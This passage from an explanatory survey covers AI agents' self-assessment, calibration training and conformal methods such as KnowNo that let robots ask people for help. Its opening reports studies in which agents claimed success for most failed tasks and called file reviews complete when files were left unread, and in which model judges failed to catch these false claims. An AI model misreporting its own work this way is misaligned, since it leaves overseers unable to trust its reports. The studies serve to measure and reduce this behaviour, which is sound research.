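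Checking individual actions did much less. In runs of 60 episodes, telling the agent when a grasp or placement had failed reduced the share of failures it reported as successes from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16). Adding automatic retries reduced it to 75% (15 of 20), but the number of false reports hardly changed. As with written plans, a task can fail even when every step works.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that software agents claimed success in 76% of their failures on AppWorld, counting only agents designed to state whether they had finished. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, language models used as judges were poor at detecting false claims of success. None had an AUROC above 0.65, even when they were told exactly what the task required. The judges appear to have relied on the agents' confident closing messages, which would also mislead a person.

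In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), 12 models had to review a set of files. They left at least one file unread in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. These reports misrepresented the models' own actions, which the models could have checked in their own records.

Models' numerical ratings of their own work can be just as misleading as their yes-or-no answers. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rate their own newly written programs from 0 to 100. Both models' ratings were about 20 points too high on average and were only weakly related to how many hidden tests each program passed.

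### Training confidence on the final outcome

Since a model writes its confidence as part of its output, reinforcement learning (RL) can reward it for accurate numbers. Earlier methods mostly rewarded confidence that matched whether a single answer or step was right. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used the result of the whole episode instead:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. At each step, it writes an action and its confidence that the attempt will succeed.
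2. When an attempt ends, every step in it receives the same label Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the confidence.
4. Training raises the probability of outputs that earned more than the average for that task.

The average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.43 for stating 90% and 0.70 for stating 0%.

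Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on recorded attempts at household tasks (ALFWorld), text games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table shows how well the model's confidence at each step separated successful episodes from failed ones. The last column gives the AUROC of a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only |
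|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

With training, the model's confidence went from near chance to clearly useful, but the simple predictor did better in two environments. This is probably because failed attempts tend to last longer, so most late steps belong to failures. A robot can't use that pattern at the start of a task. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81 while the untrained one was near chance, so training had added real information.

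That information could be about the task or about the attempt. Suppose a robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts at an easy task and two of ten at a hard one. Its adviser states 80% confidence throughout the easy attempts and 20% throughout the hard ones. Calibration is perfect, and the AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.80. But among attempts at the same task the AUROC is 0.5, because the confidence is the same whether the robot succeeds or fails. Such an adviser can help decide which tasks to give the robot, but it can't detect when an attempt is going wrong.

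The recordings contained only one attempt per task, so they could not separate these two abilities. Hathidara did so by training the model on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, with four versions of the reward. Over the first three steps, the AUROC for all attempts together rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among attempts at the same task, it did not clearly improve, going from 0.61 before training to between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. The model mostly got better at recognising hard tasks, and this gain appeared at the first step, before the model had received any feedback on its actions.

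The result in TextWorld was more hopeful. After live training there, the model also became better at telling good and bad attempts at the same task apart, but only in the first few steps.

In ALFWorld, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this apparent improvement came from the model learning that success was rare. Only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Stating 6% confidence at every step would have reduced the error even further.

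The trained confidence was still useful in practice. About 20% of attempts succeeded overall, but among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate was 49% before training and 56–66% after. Training did not make the model worse at the tasks. However, these results come from one training run per version, and they don't show whether larger models would learn to detect failing attempts.

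Without such training, larger models also struggle to foresee failure. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on long tasks and concluded that uncertainty early in a task cannot predict failure.

### Whether overconfidence shrinks as models improve

The gap between models' confidence and their accuracy has shrunk a great deal on some questions that call for a single judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to match anonymous writing to its authors. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%, and it sometimes declined to answer. Newer models are not always better calibrated, however, as DeepSeek V4, another recent model, combined low accuracy with some of the highest confidence.

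*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a similar improvement. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the best models tested in July were nearly calibrated or slightly underconfident.

The same model can be well calibrated on one kind of judgement and badly overconfident on another. On 123 questions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence ratings averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of its answers were correct. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence across four studies.

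| What GPT-5.6 Sol judged | Confidence minus actual success |
|---|---|
| Whether a portrait was AI-generated | 0.1 points |
| Who wrote an anonymous text | 1 point |
| Whether its answer to a question was right | 16 points |
| Whether it would settle an open conjecture (Ultra version) | 51 points |

The tasks differ in both difficulty and the kind of judgement, so the table can't show which matters more. It does show that a good result on quick visual judgements is weak evidence of how reliable forecasts will be for long, difficult work.

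A model can also become less overconfident by getting better at the tasks, even if its forecasts don't change. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two nine-billion-parameter models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. Adding these gaps to the actual success rates, which ranged from 42% to 73%, gives fairly similar average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80%. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident mainly because it did the tasks better. On a harder set of tasks, all three gaps grew by two or three points.

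People give better models harder tasks, so a model that keeps predicting about an 80% chance of success will look well calibrated on the tasks it has mastered and overconfident on the harder ones it gets next.

The choice of measure can also create an apparent trend. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model in each generation had a better Brier score. But that score, where lower is better, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 100% confidence scores 0.05, while a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. Even on this measure, Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worse than models from the previous generation.

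The evidence of a trend is much weaker for long tasks. In Barkan and colleagues' short coding tasks, the more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such pattern. On the longer bug fixes, self-assessment did not generally improve with ability. No study here tracks false reports by robot advisers across several model generations on the same tasks. In the most recent figures, from RUIBench, two leading models still claimed success in most of their failures.

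False reports would become rarer if models failed less. A robot that fails at 30% of its chores and claims success in 80% of those failures makes 24 false reports per hundred chores. If it failed at 5% and still claimed success in 80% of failures, it would make four. Its owner would then have good reason to trust it more and check it less, so each remaining false report might go unnoticed for longer.

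Developers could make trends much easier to measure by publishing calibration results with each new model. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 report was the last from a major developer to include calibration curves. None of the later reports in the paper's survey, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, gives any measure of calibration.

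## Asking for help, and what can be guaranteed

A robot with an unreliable adviser saves a person little work if it asks that person for help before every step. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a system that asks only some of the time and still keeps the rate of wrong choices below a limit set in advance. It does this with conformal prediction, which works even if the language model's confidence is inaccurate.

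The method suits problems that a plan checker can't settle. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, a checker can confirm that the robot could put either bowl in the microwave, but it can't determine which one the person meant. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) uses KnowNo as its example of limiting the risk of failure without verifying each action.

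### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo turns each decision into a multiple-choice question:

1. The language model receives a description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples. It writes four different options for the next step, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The system asks the model which option is correct and reads the probability of each letter. These probabilities are the model's confidence in the options.
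3. The system keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. The person stops the robot if the right option is not in the set, or supplies the action if the right option is E.

The system scores letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. A long description of the right action could score lower than a short description of the wrong one.

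### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from calibration examples, which are scenes and instructions for which people have marked the correct option. If f is the model's confidence in the correct option, the example's score is 1 − f, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little confidence. With N examples and an error allowance of ε, the cutoff is the kth smallest score, where

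k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 19 examples and a 10% error allowance, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.75. The system then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.30, the system keeps both and the robot asks for help. If it gives one option 0.80, the others share the remaining 0.20 and can't reach 0.25, so the robot acts without asking.

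This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, and then the correct option stays in the set. This argument uses only the ranking, so it holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

A stricter guarantee needs more examples. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), n examples can't support an error allowance below 1/(n + 1), so an allowance of 5% takes at least 19 examples and 1% takes at least 99.

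The 90% is also an average over every set of examples someone might have collected. With only 19 examples, the true rate has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 and tightened the threshold so that their target would hold for 99% of such sets. Marking the correct options took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

### When the model is confident and wrong

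Suppose the person meant the plastic bowl, but the model gives it only 0.15 and gives the metal bowl 0.80. Only the metal bowl passes the threshold, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. The correct option's score is 0.85, above the cutoff of 0.75. Under the guarantee, cases like this occur for at most 10% of instructions on average.

That 10% applies to all instructions, so the error rate can be much higher on those the robot carries out without help. If it asks for help with 60 of every 100 instructions, all ten permitted failures could be among the other 40, and it would get a quarter of those wrong.

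A model that is often confidently wrong leads to a lower threshold. If three of the 19 calibration examples gave the correct option a confidence of only 0.02, the 18th smallest score would be 0.98, and the system would keep any option with at least 2% confidence. The robot would ask about almost everything. An overconfident model therefore mostly takes up people's time, as long as its mistakes also show up in the calibration examples.

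### Tasks with many steps

A separate 90% guarantee for each step would not guarantee 90% success on the whole task, because the risk of error compounds over many steps. KnowNo therefore treats each whole task as one calibration example and scores it as 1 minus the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step. If the correct steps in a three-step task had confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

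The threshold calculated from these scores applies at every step of a new task. If the lowest confidence in a correct step reaches the threshold, all the others do too, so the correct option is in the set at every step. The 90% guarantee therefore covers the whole task.

The calibration tasks contain only correct steps, so they don't represent what happens after a mistake. The guarantee still holds, because it already counts a task as a failure once a correct option drops out of the set. Longer tasks tend to lower the threshold and lead to more questions, because the lowest of many confidences is usually well below a typical one.

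### How much help the robots needed

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM-2L, a Google model. A simulated robot arm had to move blocks and bowls, following instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. Of the methods tested, KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%, with 200 trials per method for each kind of vagueness.

KnowNo was mainly compared with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen level. Simple Set uses the same confidences as KnowNo but has no guarantee. For the same success rate, KnowNo needed less help, up to 24% less for the vaguest instructions.

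Ren and colleagues also ran three physical tests. In the first, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. In the second, a wheeled robot in an office kitchen put objects away or threw them out. In the third, a robot with a pair of arms was given only ambiguous instructions. It succeeded in nine of ten trials but asked for help in nine. The table gives the results of the first two tests.

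| Test and method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Decisions with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%): KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food: Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food: no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%): KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen: Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help was clearly useful, and KnowNo asked 14 percentage points less often than Simple Set in both food sorting and the kitchen. Overall, the paper reports a 10–24% reduction in help. But with KnowNo, the robot still needed help at least once in 92% of the sorting tasks, compared with 100% with Simple Set. KnowNo therefore interrupted people less often during a task, but they could rarely leave the robot alone, partly because many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

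A better model can reduce the number of questions the robot asks. When Ren and colleagues planned the kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help 86% of the time.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a model to ask for help less often. They used Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, in the BabyAI grid world. Before training, the model was so often confidently wrong that all six actions stayed in the set at every step, so the robot always needed help. The training rewards correct actions and adds a penalty when the set contains both the correct action and a rival. For instance, if the threshold is 0.25 and the rival scores 0.35, the penalty is proportional to the difference, 0.10.

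Fine-tuning without the penalty reduced the share of steps that needed help from 100% to 12.7%. Adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7%, and the share of missions completed without any questions rose from 41% to 50%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model more accurate. The penalty mattered less as the target became stricter. It reduced the share of steps that needed help from 3.7% to 1.0% at a target of 85%, but only from 14.4% to 13.3% at 96%.

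### People, motors and cameras

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks about 60% of instructions and the person answers wrongly 5% of the time, a 90% guarantee falls to 0.90 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 87%. When a long task has several acceptable plans, the proof also requires the person to choose the acceptable option the model was most confident in. Ren and colleagues therefore listed the options from most to least confident and asked the person for the first acceptable one.

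The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not failures in carrying it out, such as dropping a bottle. In the kitchen test, 87% of plans were correct, which met the target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Perception is a third source of failure, because KnowNo assumes that the text description of the scene is correct. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that has to put a book on a shelf. A radio is visible behind its gripper, and the vision-language model wrongly classifies the robot as already holding the book. The robot would drive to the shelf before discovering the mistake. The paper's system, RoVLaP, keeps the model's probabilities for facts like whether the robot is holding the book, and searches for a plan that allows for the uncertainty.

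Suppose the description is right 95% of the time, the choice of action 90% and the movement 87%. If the three steps are independent and all must go right, the robot succeeds about 74% of the time.

Conformal prediction can also cover some errors in perception. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) gives each cell of a robot's map a set of possible labels. The calibration accounts for every path the robot might take, so the guarantee doesn't depend on choosing one route in advance. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) includes a version for finding objects in images. The robot keeps a set of image regions that might show the right object and checks them with the person. Neither method guarantees that the robot will grasp the object.

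### When new cases differ from the old ones

The ranking argument fails if the new cases come from a different source. A threshold based on examples from an office kitchen carries no guarantee in a family's kitchen, where people may use different words and own different things. Changing the language model also changes the scores, so the threshold must be recalibrated.

One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose half of the calibration cases come from kitchens, but the robot will spend 90% of its time in one. Each kitchen case then gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each non-kitchen case gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* recommends this kind of correction for mild shifts, and *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops one specifically for language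 models. But weighting requires a good estimate of how the mix of cases has changed, and it can't correct for situations missing from the calibration cases.

It also can't help when the question stays the same but something else changes the model's answer. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated a model on its own answers and then showed it other models' answers. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, the share of answer sets containing the right one fell from 90% to 74%. A robot team that calibrates its adviser alone and later adds a second model to discuss each step could lose its guarantee this way.

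Some shifts do little harm. Wang and colleagues tested their trained model on 80 missions with new objects in a smaller grid, using the old threshold. With help, the plans were correct 98% of the time, above the 95% target. But the new missions were probably easier, since the model completed 72% of them without asking for help, compared with 50% of the original ones, so the result is weak evidence that the threshold would meet the target in a harder setting.

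### An average can hide the hard cases

Even if nothing changes, a guarantee that holds on average may fail badly where it matters most. Suppose 80 of every 100 instructions are clear and 20 are ambiguous. If the correct option stays in the set for 79 of the clear ones and 11 of the ambiguous ones, the total is 90, which meets a 90% guarantee. But the set omits the correct option for 45% of the ambiguous instructions, where the owner most needs the robot to ask. The error margin that Shihab and colleagues calculated also held on average but not when advice could make a difference.

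Setting a separate threshold for each kind of instruction would help, but each kind needs its own calibration examples, and the robot has to identify each instruction's kind. Dangerous situations are rare, so examples of them are the hardest to collect. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes another approach, which is to learn a score that takes the context into account.

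The basic guarantee also counts all failures equally. Bringing the wrong soda uses up as much of the error allowance as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. An owner who cares mainly about fires would need a much stricter limit on dangerous actions than on mistakes with drinks.

### Models that hide their probabilities

KnowNo needs the probability of each answer letter, which some commercial models don't provide. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* instead uses the frequency of each answer when the model is asked the same question many times. If the model chooses the plastic bowl in 14 of 20 runs and the metal bowl in 6, the frequencies are 0.70 and 0.30.

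Ren and colleagues had tried a similar count, without conformal calibration, by prompting the model 20 times with different examples. This often worked well but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenes the model never chose the correct option, so its frequency was zero, the same as an absurd option's.

A model's probabilities may not be useful even when they are available. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 kitchen tasks, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. One clear instruction is to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, for example, and its ambiguous version is to pour it into "a mug" when there are several. They tested KnowNo, a variant of KnowNo that also checks whether an action is possible and safe, and a method that needs no probabilities. All three performed poorly with four models, the best of which was GPT-4. They concluded that token probabilities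 are probably a poor measure of uncertainty.

They also distinguish questions a person would welcome from those that would only annoy. A good robot should ask which mug someone prefers, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. A coverage guarantee limits wrong choices but doesn't limit unnecessary questions.

### When in a task asking still helps

A robot may also need to ask for missing facts when its instruction is clear, such as where the notebook is. In *Asking Before Acting* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 ask such questions in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores, and its success rate rose from about 64% to 84%. The answers came from another language model that had a list of where everything was.

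Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the timing of an answer affects an agent's success. They removed a piece of information from a task's instructions and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally requires. The agent could not ask for it sooner. The missing information was sometimes the goal, such as what the agent should produce, and sometimes an input, such as which data to use. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

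| When the information arrived | Using tools: goal | Using tools: input | Repairing software: goal | Repairing software: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

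In the tool tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30%, most of the benefit was gone. Supplying missing inputs helped less, and the benefit faded more gradually. A third set of tasks, set in a simulated company, was so difficult that timing made no clear difference.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking, but these results don't support that as a general rule. In software repair, even the answers that arrived latest were better than none. The table's largest drop compared with never asking is from 33% to 25%, or about two of 28 combinations of model and task, which could easily be chance. When the tool tasks lacked background knowledge instead, agents succeeded 60% of the time without it and 40% of the time when it arrived after 70% of the work, a difference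 of one combination out of five.

The models rarely asked early when the choice was theirs. In 100 sessions each on the company tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions (3% compared with 11%), though the models also differ in other ways.

The best time to ask may be even earlier for robots than for these software agents, because a robot that learns about a milk allergy after pouring the milk can't redo its work as easily.

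### Training a model to ask

Prompts alone may not teach a model when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables, some of which left out a detail such as the year. With a prompt that let it choose between asking and answering, the model asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions but only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

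The CIGAsk method uses reinforcement learning with three rewards, including one for the final answer and one for asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. It gets no extra reward for answering a clear question directly.

The third reward measures how useful the person's reply was. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it:

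gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3 ≈ 1.1, which CIGAsk multiplies by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.33. "Which period are you asking about?" gets a higher reward than "Could you provide more context?" if only the reply to the first question supplies the missing year.

| Training | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
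|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| All three rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| No reward for timing | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| No reward for useful replies | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |

The reward for timing made the model ask for clarification far more often when it needed to, and the reward for useful replies improved its answers after it had asked. But it still asked too often. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so in 100 questions the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, making roughly three in five of its requests unnecessary.

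Li and colleagues trained and tested the model with GPT-4o simulating a cooperative user who fully understood the question. A robot's real owner may misunderstand the question, change their mind or be out of the room when the robot asks.
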